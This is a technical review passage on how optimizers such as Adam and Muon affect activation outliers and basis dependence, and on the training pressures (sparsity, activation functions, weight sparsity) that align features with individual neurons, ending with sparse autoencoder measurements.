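Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for their models, against 1,818.56 for standard ones. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes their largest test as a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens. Low kurtosis helps when engineers quantize a model, or round its numbers to save memory, because a few extreme values force coarse rounding on all the others. At four bits per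 number, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model.

This comparison alone does not isolate the effect of Muon, because Park and colleagues also introduced a trained projection of the embeddings and a normalization layer with a single scale. *Survey of Optimizers* warns against crediting the optimizer with the whole effect. In the earlier 200-million-parameter experiment, single-scale normalization did not remove the outliers from a model trained with Adam.

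Other results suggest that factors besides the optimizer also matter. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes both AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and transformers that normalize before each block as prone to outliers. In *μnit Scaling* (2025), standard models with 1 to 13 billion parameters all had outliers in the inputs to their blocks, but models with a different scheme for scaling weights and activations did not. The paper does not identify the mechanism. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), which compares optimizers only for fine-tuning, Muon gave slightly lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks.

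Leading models now use different optimizers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) examined 28 high-scoring language models and found that every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that used Muon. Muon applies only to weight matrices, and developers usually train bias terms, embeddings and the output layer with a form of Adam. A model trained with Muon therefore still has some parameters whose updates depend on the coordinate system.

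### A test for equivariance

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general criterion for a matrix stored as a product, W = UVᵀ. U and V each have k columns, which define k latent axes corresponding to the neurons of a linear hidden layer. Rotating both factors by the same orthogonal matrix Q leaves W unchanged. If gradient descent starts from the rotated factors, they remain rotated by Q relative to the original run, and W is the same at every step.

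Let G be the gradient for one factor and Φ(G) the update that an optimizer computes from it without using earlier gradients. Equivariance requires Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every Q. Singh, adapting a known characterization of equivariant functions, shows that this holds exactly when

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. One direction is easy to check: (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ equals GGᵀ, so H stays the same and the final G supplies the rotation. For gradient descent, H is a multiple of the identity matrix. For Muon without momentum, it is a multiple of the inverse square root of GGᵀ. If an optimizer instead applies one fixed function to each entry of G separately, and there are at least two latent axes, the function must be linear to pass. Adam's first step, which keeps little more than the sign of each entry, fails.

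Many optimizers can also be described as steepest descent, which chooses the step that reduces the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. The optimizer depends on how size is measured. Using the square root of the step's summed squares gives gradient descent, and using the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, gives Muon. Using the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute entry, gives a step with the same magnitude in every entry, as in Adam's first step. An optimizer is equivariant if rotating the latent axes never changes its norm and it breaks any ties equivariantly. Rotation preserves the first two norms but can change the maximum norm.

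### Nine optimizers on one problem

Singh compared nine optimizers on matrix sensing, the task of recovering a hidden matrix from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. The hidden matrix was 40 by 40 with rank 3, and there were 462 measurements, twice the number of free parameters in such a matrix. Many matrices of higher rank also fit the measurements. The estimate was a product of factors with 40 columns and tiny random starting values, and no penalty favored low rank. Each optimizer ran until it fit the measurements almost exactly. The table gives averages over three runs at each optimizer's best learning rate. The error is the distance from the hidden matrix divided by that matrix's norm, and effective rank measures how many singular values contribute appreciably.

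| Optimizer | Equivariant | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Scalar-Adam is Adam with one shared denominator for all weights. Shampoo rescales the gradient matrix from both sides using accumulated products of past gradients. Lion and Signum take the signs of averaged gradients. The other optimizers are closely related to Adam.

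The two groups' results don't overlap here, but equivariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Signum, which is not equivariant, recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed over a longer run. Shampoo, which is equivariant, did worse than Adam at four of five larger problem sizes. Another equivariant method, which Singh built as a counterexample, had an error of 0.61, and Muon, also equivariant, recovered the matrix poorly at low learning rates.

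Adam's result could come from its lack of equivariance or from its uneven step sizes, and a modified Adam separates the two. The modified version shares a denominator across each row of a factor, which restores equivariance but still gives different rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, compared with 0.570 for Adam and 0.201 for scalar-Adam in the same test. Restoring equivariance therefore closed about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. The rest came from the uneven step sizes, which let weak directions grow early rather than after the strong ones.

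In this problem, the matrix Adam fits depends on the choice of latent axes, but its average error does not. In each of twelve sensing problems, Singh started Adam from four random rotations of the same factors, and the fitted matrix changed by about a third of its size. Merely reordering the axes and flipping signs left the fitted matrix the same to within rounding error. The average error was 0.537 with the rotations and 0.544 without them, a difference within the noise. No latent basis can be best for Adam on average here, because the Gaussian starting values make every rotated start as likely as the original.

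This result concerns the quality of the product UVᵀ. The experiment did not measure whether Adam put each component of the matrix on its own latent axis, and the result would hold even if Adam did so in every run.

### The same dependence inside attention

Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together also leaves its output unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two copies in each pair initially computed the same function, were trained on the same data and differed only in a random rotation of each head's queries and keys.

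With SGD and scalar-Adam, the copies remained the same apart from rounding error. With Adam, their outputs diverged on the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as those of a control pair that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the products of the heads' query and key matrices differed by 56 percent relative to their size. The rotation changed which solution Adam found but had little effect on accuracy. Muon's copies also diverged later in training, but no more than their control pair, which suggests that numerical error was the cause.

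Lowering the learning rate does not remove the effect. On matrices made from aerial and satellite images, Singh lowered it until scalar-Adam's solution nearly matched gradient descent's. For one image, scalar-Adam's solution then differed from gradient descent's by 0.045 percent, while Adam's differed by 17.5 percent.

### Rotating the parameters or the data

Adam can train a full-sized network faster in its usual coordinates than in randomly rotated ones. Maes and colleagues rotated each gradient, computed Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotated the step back. A random rotation that mixed all the weights slowed the training of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, by 16 percent. It slowed the training of an image transformer by 96 percent but hardly affected a convolutional image network.

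The harm from rotation depended on which weights it mixed. Mixing only the incoming weights of each neuron did no significant harm, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. A neuron that reads the residual stream has one incoming weight per channel, so Adam's speed did not depend on handling the channels separately within a neuron. The usual coordinates were also not the best ones, since GPT-2 trained even faster when Maes and colleagues used the singular directions of each layer's gradient as axes. These experiments measure training speed, which may be unrelated to where features lie.

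Rotating the data can change what a network trained with Adam learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two inputs. One class formed two clusters and the other formed a single cluster opposite them, so the best boundary between the classes was bent. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent learns a straight boundary on such data, whereas a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients learns a bent one. After the data was rotated by π/32 (less than six degrees), both Adam and the simplified version learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one from gradient descent.

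DePavia and colleagues proved that, for the simplified version, the boundary after rotation is the line x₁ = −x₂. This line is at 45 degrees to both axes, so the classifier gives the two inputs equal weight. The solution depends strongly on the axes but does not lie along either of them.

### Dependence without sparsity

A procedure can depend on the coordinates and still work against sparsity in them. For example, suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Steepest descent changes only the first weight if the step's L1 norm is limited, but changes both weights by the same amount if its maximum norm is limited, even though both rules depend on the axes.

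The same contrast holds for complete solutions. Suppose Adam trains the two weights of a linear regression, starting at zero, on the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so the second weight's average gradient is always twice the first's. The square root of its average squared gradient is also twice the first's, so the factor of two cancels when Adam divides the average gradient by this root. If we ignore ε, both weights move by equal amounts on every step and end at (2/3, 2/3), the solution with the smallest maximum norm. In the picture of shapes growing around the origin, the maximum norm is a square with its corners on the diagonals, and it first touches the line at the corner (2/3, 2/3).

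Repeating the calculation in axes turned by 45 degrees gives (0, 1), again in the original coordinates.

| Method | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, gradient descent | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Diagonal network, gradient descent, tiny start | (0, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Ordinary regression, Adam | (2/3, 2/3) | (0, 1) |

The exact reversal between the last two rows happens only in two dimensions, where a diamond is a rotated square. But in any number of dimensions, the corners of the L1 shape have one nonzero coordinate, and the corners of the maximum-norm shape have coordinates of equal magnitude.

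Adam can also cancel the sparsity bias of a diagonal network. If the network starts with equal parameters, the gradients for its second weight are again twice those for its first. Adam removes this factor of two, so the weights grow together to (2/3, 2/3), however small the starting value. More generally, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) notes that sign-based descent on a diagonal network follows the same path as an idealized Muon, and that both lose gradient descent's tendency to learn components one at a time.

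Singh analyzes this loss of ordering in a model with two independent components. Suppose their final strengths are 1 and 0.5 and both start at one millionth. When the stronger component reaches 90 percent of its final strength, gradient descent has learned only about 0.6 percent of the weaker one. If the underlying factors grow at equal speed, as under sign-based descent or an idealized Muon, the weaker component has already been fully learned by then. Muon is rotation-equivariant and Adam is not, so losing the ordering is separate from depending on a basis.

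Moving all weights at equal speed is a disadvantage in noisy regression. Warmuth and colleagues derived the path of Adagrad, a predecessor of Adam that divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. For the sparse target described earlier, Adagrad and Adam curve away from the target and learn the noise before the signal. Suppose the least-squares solution is (1, 0.05), where the second weight is pure noise. When the first weight reaches 0.5, gradient descent has brought the second to 0.025, half its final value, while sign-based descent has already brought it to 0.05. A diagonal network with a tiny starting value has hardly moved the second weight. The versions of Adagrad and Adam used in practice have this bias because they treat each weight separately. The full versions, which use complete matrices of gradient products, are rotation invariant.

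DePavia and colleagues cite a proof that Adam, with suitable learning rates, converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin for a given maximum norm of the weights. They also cite work that identifies the maximum norm as an implicit penalty in AdamW. These results parallel the L1 solution for diagonal networks, but the maximum norm can stay small with many nonzero weights, as long as none is large. The results concern linear classifiers and the sizes of weights, so they do not determine which features a hidden neuron in a deep network represents.

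### Large channels and small weights

A bias toward weights of similar size is compatible with a few enormous channels, because a channel's value is a sum over many weights. Limiting the largest weight therefore does not limit the largest activation. If 1,000 inputs of size 1 reach a channel through weights of 0.02, and all the signs agree, the channel has a value of 20. A channel that receives one such input through a weight of 0.5 has a value of only 0.5.

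Adam's formula also allows some channels to grow much more than others. A weight whose gradient is 0.001 on every step moves at the full learning rate, because m and √v are equal, while a weight whose gradient alternates between 1 and −1 hardly moves, because m is near zero and √v is 1. If a few channels received small but consistent gradients, the weights that write to them could grow together for a long time. Adam might produce outliers this way, but the experiments above do not test this explanation.

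An activation vector can also have high kurtosis without being sparse. In the example with a kurtosis of 73, all 1,280 entries are nonzero, and removing the large entry would leave an ordinary dense vector.

No one has shown that outlier channels are interpretable features. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah asked what these channels represent but did not answer the question. Their rotated models did equally well without outliers in the residual stream, so good predictions do not require them there. *S2D* treats the dominant directions in a network as meaningful but their extreme size as unnecessary. Kurtosis does not show what a channel represents, because a channel with the same huge value on every token would raise it as much as one that responded to a single concept. Outlier channels are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and the outlier experiments did not test whether Adam aligns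 features with neurons.

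## Training pressures that put features on single neurons

Researchers can find out what aligns features with neurons by training networks that differ in one respect and then examining the neurons. The earliest such experiments used toy models, small networks trained on artificial data. Because researchers choose the features in this data, they can present one at a time and record which neurons respond. Nobody has a complete list of the features in real text or images, so experiments on larger models rely on indirect measures, such as how easily a person can describe what a neuron responds to.

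### How often features occur

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five ReLU neurons to reproduce ten input features. The hidden layer computed h = ReLU(Wx) and the output was ReLU(Wᵀh + b), so each feature had the same weights going in and coming out. The loss weighted each feature three quarters as much as the previous one. They varied how often the features were present, trained 1,000 networks for each solution they show, and examined the one with the lowest loss.

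| Chance that a feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | Other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | Two share three features |
| 15% | 2 | Three share five features |
| 12% | 1 | Four share six features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | Five share eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | Each feature has its own pair of neurons |

Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so they can share neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough to give each feature in the last row a different pair.

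The weights showed no such pattern when the hidden layer was linear. The ReLU therefore gave the features axes to align with, and how often the features occurred determined whether each one had its own neuron.

Copying an input doesn't require a ReLU, though. When the hidden layer had biases (constants added before the ReLU), training made them all positive, so the layer became linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which a linear network cannot do. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons. A network with three features and six neurons learned to use one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values.

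### Equally good solutions

Those ten features had only five neurons, whereas *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) studied networks with more neurons than features, typically 1,024 ReLU neurons for 512 features. A random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features from those numbers. On average, eight features were present at once.

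For each neuron, they divided its response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all 512 features, presented one at a time. This ratio is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single feature and ½ for one that responds equally to two. They called a neuron monosemantic if the ratio was above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how many of their neurons were monosemantic. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Because the loss was the same, the path that training took must have determined whether features aligned with neurons in this task.

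The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, and a negative bias filters out the resulting interference.

Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started the biases near −1, low enough to keep every neuron inactive. Inactive ReLU neurons have no gradient, so the team added a weak pull on the biases toward zero until some neurons began to respond, and removed it for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested and reached a slightly lower loss. This worked about as well as an explicit penalty on activations.

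Even the most monosemantic networks kept roughly 64 neurons, about one per input dimension, that responded to many features. Together these neurons computed a linear correction to the output. The networks had plenty of spare neurons, so these neurons were polysemantic because of their function, not because of a shortage of neurons.

The results also depended on the task. When the networks had to recover absolute values, the more monosemantic ones had lower losses. On this task, negative starting biases reliably produced mostly monosemantic networks only if the learning rate was high or the pull on the biases was weak.

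### Chance overlaps at the start

An explicit sparsity penalty can align features with neurons and still leave some neurons with two features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, because it depends on the random starting weights and occurs even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Their basic model has n features, m hidden neurons and no nonlinear function in the hidden layer. Each training input contains exactly one feature. If wᵢ is the list of weights connecting feature i to the m neurons, the network's output for feature j, when only feature i is present, is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ). The loss adds up, over all features i,

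(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁.

The first term makes each feature reproduce itself, the second penalizes interference, and the third penalizes the L1 norm of the hidden activations.

Suppose interference is negligible at first. Apart from constant factors, gradient flow changes the weight from feature i to neuron k at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)·wᵢₖ − λ·sign(wᵢₖ).

The first part stretches the vector wᵢ without turning it, so it favors no axes. The penalty reduces the absolute value of every weight by the same amount. Weights larger in absolute value than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, while smaller ones shrink. As ‖wᵢ‖ approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one with the largest starting weight.

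The same neuron may win two features. With random starting weights, feature i is equally likely to have its largest weight on any of the m neurons, and the chance that feature j has its largest weight on the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then activates the output for the other, and the interference term drives the smaller weight off the neuron. In the other half, the signs differ, so wᵢ·wⱼ is negative and the output ReLU removes the interference. Nothing then separates the features, and the expected number of lasting collisions is about

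n(n − 1)/(4m).

| Neurons m, for n = 256 features | Expected lasting collisions |
|---|---|
| 256 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 4 |
| 16,320 | 1 |

The number of neurons needed to avoid collisions thus grows with the square of the number of features. In experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, Lecomte and colleagues found that the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula closely.

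The count depends on the model's features never occurring together and on its neurons being able to take negative values. A neuron can then represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. If both features were present at equal strength, their effects would cancel and the network would miss both, so training on such inputs would tend to separate them. A hidden ReLU would erase one of the two features, but the gated units in many current language models can output either sign.

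The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. By the survey's standard, researchers must recover more features than the layer has neurons to demonstrate superposition, and finding polysemantic neurons is not enough.

### Non-negative neurons and the cost of activity

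In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) started from the facts that neurons in the brain cannot fire at negative rates and that firing uses energy. They asked when each neuron would respond to only one factor, given factors that vary independently and continuously, such as an object's position and color.

Suppose two factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that tracks only the first has the value e₁ + b, where b must be at least 1 to keep the value from going negative. A neuron with the value 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + b has the same variance, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but its b must be at least 1.4. If energy is the average squared activity, then with the smallest allowed b the first neuron uses ⅓ + 1² = 1.33 and the second uses ⅓ + 1.4² = 2.29.

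In general, the smallest possible constant is proportional to the L1 norm of the neuron's weights on the factors, and the amount of variation depends on their L2 norm. So for a given amount of variation, energy is lowest when all of the neuron's weight is on one factor. The L1 norm again favors the axes, but here the axes are those of the independent factors, regardless of how the inputs mix them.

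Whittington and colleagues proved this for neurons that depend linearly on the factors. A second theorem extends it to networks that see only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct those mixtures. It requires that the factors' directions in the data be at right angles and equally long. In a correction to the paper, they show that this theorem fails if neurons may respond nonlinearly. Their counterexample has four neurons,

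ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v),

where u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Every neuron mixes both factors, yet the total energy is ⅔, half that of the best linear arrangement. Replacing u and v with e₁ and e₂ also gives ⅔, so the energy cost has no preference between neurons that separate the factors and neurons that mix them. In the earlier example of two ReLU inputs that required outputs at right angles, the cheapest solution was to separate them, but each of those inputs contained a single feature that was never negative.

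The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. In one test, small linear networks were trained to turn one mixture of six factors into another. Each neuron came to track one factor when the training loss penalized negative activity, squared activity and squared weights, but removing any one of these penalties left the factors mixed. The weight penalty matters because without it a network could shrink its activity and compensate with larger outgoing weights.

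ReLU networks with five hidden layers also separated the factors in every layer when the data were linear mixtures of them. When the inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors, only the later layers separated them. On a standard set of artificial images with six known factors, networks trained under the same pressures scored competitively with methods designed to separate factors, and adding a ReLU to one of those methods improved its score.

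Whittington and colleagues found that sparsity penalties did not separate the factors, but an L1 penalty on activations did put features on single neurons in Lecomte and colleagues' model. The difference may come from the data. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, only one feature is present at a time, so a single active neuron can represent each input. Whittington and colleagues' factors all vary on every input, so there is little reason to expect a sparse representation of them.

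### The shape of the activation function

Designers can change the nonlinear function instead of adding a penalty. In 2022, Anthropic researchers tested the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, in language models. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives much larger shares to larger numbers. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share.

With four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same L2 norm, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron is almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its length.

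The researchers compared models of five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. A few of them evaluated 600 neurons in total. For each neuron, an evaluator looked at text that strongly activated it and judged whether the neuron had an obvious interpretation, without knowing which kind of model it came from. The evaluators found an obvious interpretation for 35 percent of neurons in ordinary models and 60 percent in models with SoLU.

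On its own, SoLU reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization layer after SoLU restored performance but may have weakened the pressure to put features on single neurons, because the layer can enlarge small activations that SoLU has suppressed. The researchers suspected that features spread over many neurons survived in those small activations. An evaluator who sees only the text that activates a neuron most strongly would miss these features, so the increase to 60 percent may overstate how many features moved onto single neurons.

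SoLU makes neurons compete with one another, which ordinary activation functions do not. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether simply applying a function to each neuron separately is enough to draw activations toward the axes. He trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input, on small photographs. One network in each pair applied the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to every coordinate. The other applied it to the length of the whole vector and kept the direction:

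f(x) = tanh(‖x‖)·x/‖x‖.

The two functions agree along the axes. For (1, 0), both give (0.76, 0), but for (1, 1), the elementwise function gives (0.76, 0.76) and the second gives (0.63, 0.63). The second function commutes with every rotation, so it does not privilege any basis, and Bird designed the rest of the network to have no preferred axes either.

He examined a layer of 18 neurons that came before any nonlinear function, so such a function could affect the activations only through training. For every pair of neuron axes, he selected the activation vectors that lay close to the plane containing both and plotted where they were densest.

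With elementwise tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams during training. Most beams lay along the axes or the diagonals between them. The number of vectors close to the planes rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000. With the rotation-symmetric function, that number stayed near 2,000, and the activations remained spread out or formed clusters unrelated to the axes. Elementwise and rotation-symmetric versions of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, differed in a similar way.

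An earlier experiment supports the causal link. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), Bird built an activation function whose preferred directions can be rotated freely, and reported that the activations followed those directions.

The diagonal beams depend on the axes, but each lies halfway between two of them, so any feature it represents is spread over two neurons. Bird also measured where activations were dense without identifying what most of the beams represented. His experiments therefore establish that an elementwise function can organize a layer around its neurons, but not that it gives each feature its own neuron.

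### Products in the first layer of a nonlinear network

The sparsity bias of a diagonal network acts on weights rather than activations. Warmuth and colleagues built this bias into a nonlinear classifier by replacing each first-layer weight with a product of two parameters. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten categories.

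| Input | Accuracy with ordinary weights | Accuracy with products |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 85% | 85% |
| Image and an equal number of noise pixels | 71% | 85% |
| Image, noise and the correct label | 98% | 100% |

When the input included noise pixels, the ordinary network gave the noise nearly as much weight as the image, while the network with products gave the image much more weight. When the input also included the correct label, the network with products gave almost no weight to anything else. The bias toward few inputs therefore appears in a network with hidden layers as well as in linear regression.

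Warmuth and colleagues did not test what the hidden neurons represented, and a neuron that ignores noise pixels can still respond to both shoes and shirts.

Sparse weights could affect hidden features if they came after a hidden layer, because their inputs would then be neurons. If the feature for French lies on one neuron, the next layer can read it with a single nonzero weight. If the feature lies at 45 degrees to each of two neurons, the next layer needs two nonzero weights. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, reading a feature along a random direction takes about 1,000. A limit on the number of nonzero weights would therefore favor putting the earlier layer's features on single neurons.

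### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) imposed such a limit throughout a language model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step of AdamW, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The limit also covered the weights that read from and write to the residual stream, so it privileged the stream's channels as well as the MLP neurons.

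To measure the effect, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks in which the model must pick one of two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of neurons and channels and the nonzero weights connecting them, that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same training loss. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

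Gao and colleagues also studied three circuits by hand, because a small circuit does not by itself prove that each neuron represents one feature. The circuit that closes strings uses two MLP neurons in the first layer. One responds to any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit.

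Even this much pressure did not align every feature with a single neuron. Only some circuit components had a single meaning across the whole training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may help the model, or that their models may need to be much wider.

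The experiment also combined weight sparsity with activation sparsity, because only about one in four activations could be nonzero. Weight sparsity seems to have had an effect of its own. With sparser weights, more neurons could be active at once before features became polysemantic, and residual stream activations became more concentrated on a few channels.

Sparse weights made the models less capable at a fixed size. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both capability and interpretability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

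In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested whether single weights have meanings. This is a stricter test than whether neurons do, because a weight can be easy to describe only if both of the things it connects are. The paper compared weight-sparse models of code and short stories with dense controls, including Pythia-70m, a small public language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense ones.

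### Which pressures ordinary training contains

Every ordinary MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the pressure that Bird isolated is present in all of them. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, is also common and is part of AdamW. It resembles the weight penalty that Whittington and colleagues used, and it strengthens the pressure to use few neurons. In their linear networks, however, a weight penalty separated the factors only when combined with non-negativity and a penalty on activity.

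Standard language-model training has no activity penalty. ReLU neurons are never negative, but gated units can be, so models such as Llama also lack the pressure from non-negativity. Their gated units have no biases, so Jermyn and colleagues' method of starting the biases below zero can't be applied to them directly. All training uses a learning rate, but nobody has shown that raising it makes a large language model's neurons more monosemantic.

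Of the interventions tested on language models, SoLU and removing most weights have the clearest effects, but ordinary training includes neither. Even with elementwise activation functions, Gao and colleagues' dense models needed circuits sixteen times as large as those in sparse models with the same loss.

Ordinary training also pushes against putting features on single neurons. Most properties of text are rare, and a model benefits from representing many of them. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, even the best solutions had no monosemantic neurons under these conditions. The pressures in ordinary training therefore give reason to expect some alignment between features and neurons, but no reason to expect one feature per neuron.

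## How sparse autoencoders choose directions, and how far those lie from neurons

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to locate a language model's features. An SAE rebuilds each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Most of these directions do not coincide with neurons, which may be due to how the model stores its features or to how the SAE works.

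### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths,

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b).

The matrix E has one row for each feature, b holds one bias for each feature, and c is a fixed offset. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the strengths:

x̂ = Df + c.

Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the average of

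‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The columns have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could double every column and halve every strength, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths. Others use JumpReLU, which sets a strength to zero if it is below a trained threshold.

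The L1 norm applies to f, not to the neurons' values in x, so the loss does not depend on the neuron basis. To check this, suppose we rotate every activation vector by R. If we also replace E with ERᵀ, D with RD and c with Rc, the encoder computes

ERᵀ(Rx − Rc) + b = E(x − c) + b,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The strengths stay the same, and so does their L1 norm. The decoder now produces Rx̂, and the distance from Rx to Rx̂ equals the distance from x to x̂. Every dictionary therefore has a rotated counterpart with exactly the same loss on the rotated activations.

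In the two-neuron layer with features for French and cooking, suppose an input has French at strength 3 and cooking at strength 1. A dictionary with one direction per feature gives strengths of 3 and 1, with an L1 norm of 4, whether the features lie on the neuron axes or at 45 degrees to them. In the 45-degree layout, the neurons' values are (1.41, 2.83), so a dictionary made of the neuron axes would give a larger L1 norm, 4.24.

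Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam, whose steps depend on the axes, so the symmetry of the loss does not carry over exactly to the trained dictionary. But the loss has no term that favors directions matching neurons, so any matches are probably due to structure in the activations.

### The first measurements on MLP neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 ReLU neurons of a one-layer language model. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. Each entry of a dictionary direction is that direction's weight on one neuron.

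One feature was active almost only on Arabic script. Its direction had 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1, about twice as many as a random direction would have, and the three largest of these were negative. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. It was also the best match for a Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. Bricken and colleagues picked these features because they were easy to test, so they may not be typical.

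Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, made a broader measurement on another one-layer model and reported it in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. A single neuron accounted well for 4 percent of the dictionary directions, and two to ten neurons for another 4 percent. The other 92 percent spread their weight over many neurons. The kurtosis nevertheless showed that the neuron basis was privileged.

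Such percentages have a ceiling. Even if each of 512 neurons matched a different feature in a dictionary of 4,096, only 12.5 percent of the features would match a neuron.

Bricken and colleagues also compared how interpretable features and neurons were. One team member scored both without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used descriptions of features and neurons to judge which words they promoted. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, the comparison covered only a very small model.

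### Neuron features in larger models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured alignment with neurons in models with up to 27 billion parameters. It mainly studied transcoders, which have the same sparse design as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Training a transcoder never uses the values of the MLP's hidden neurons, so any match with those neurons is informative.

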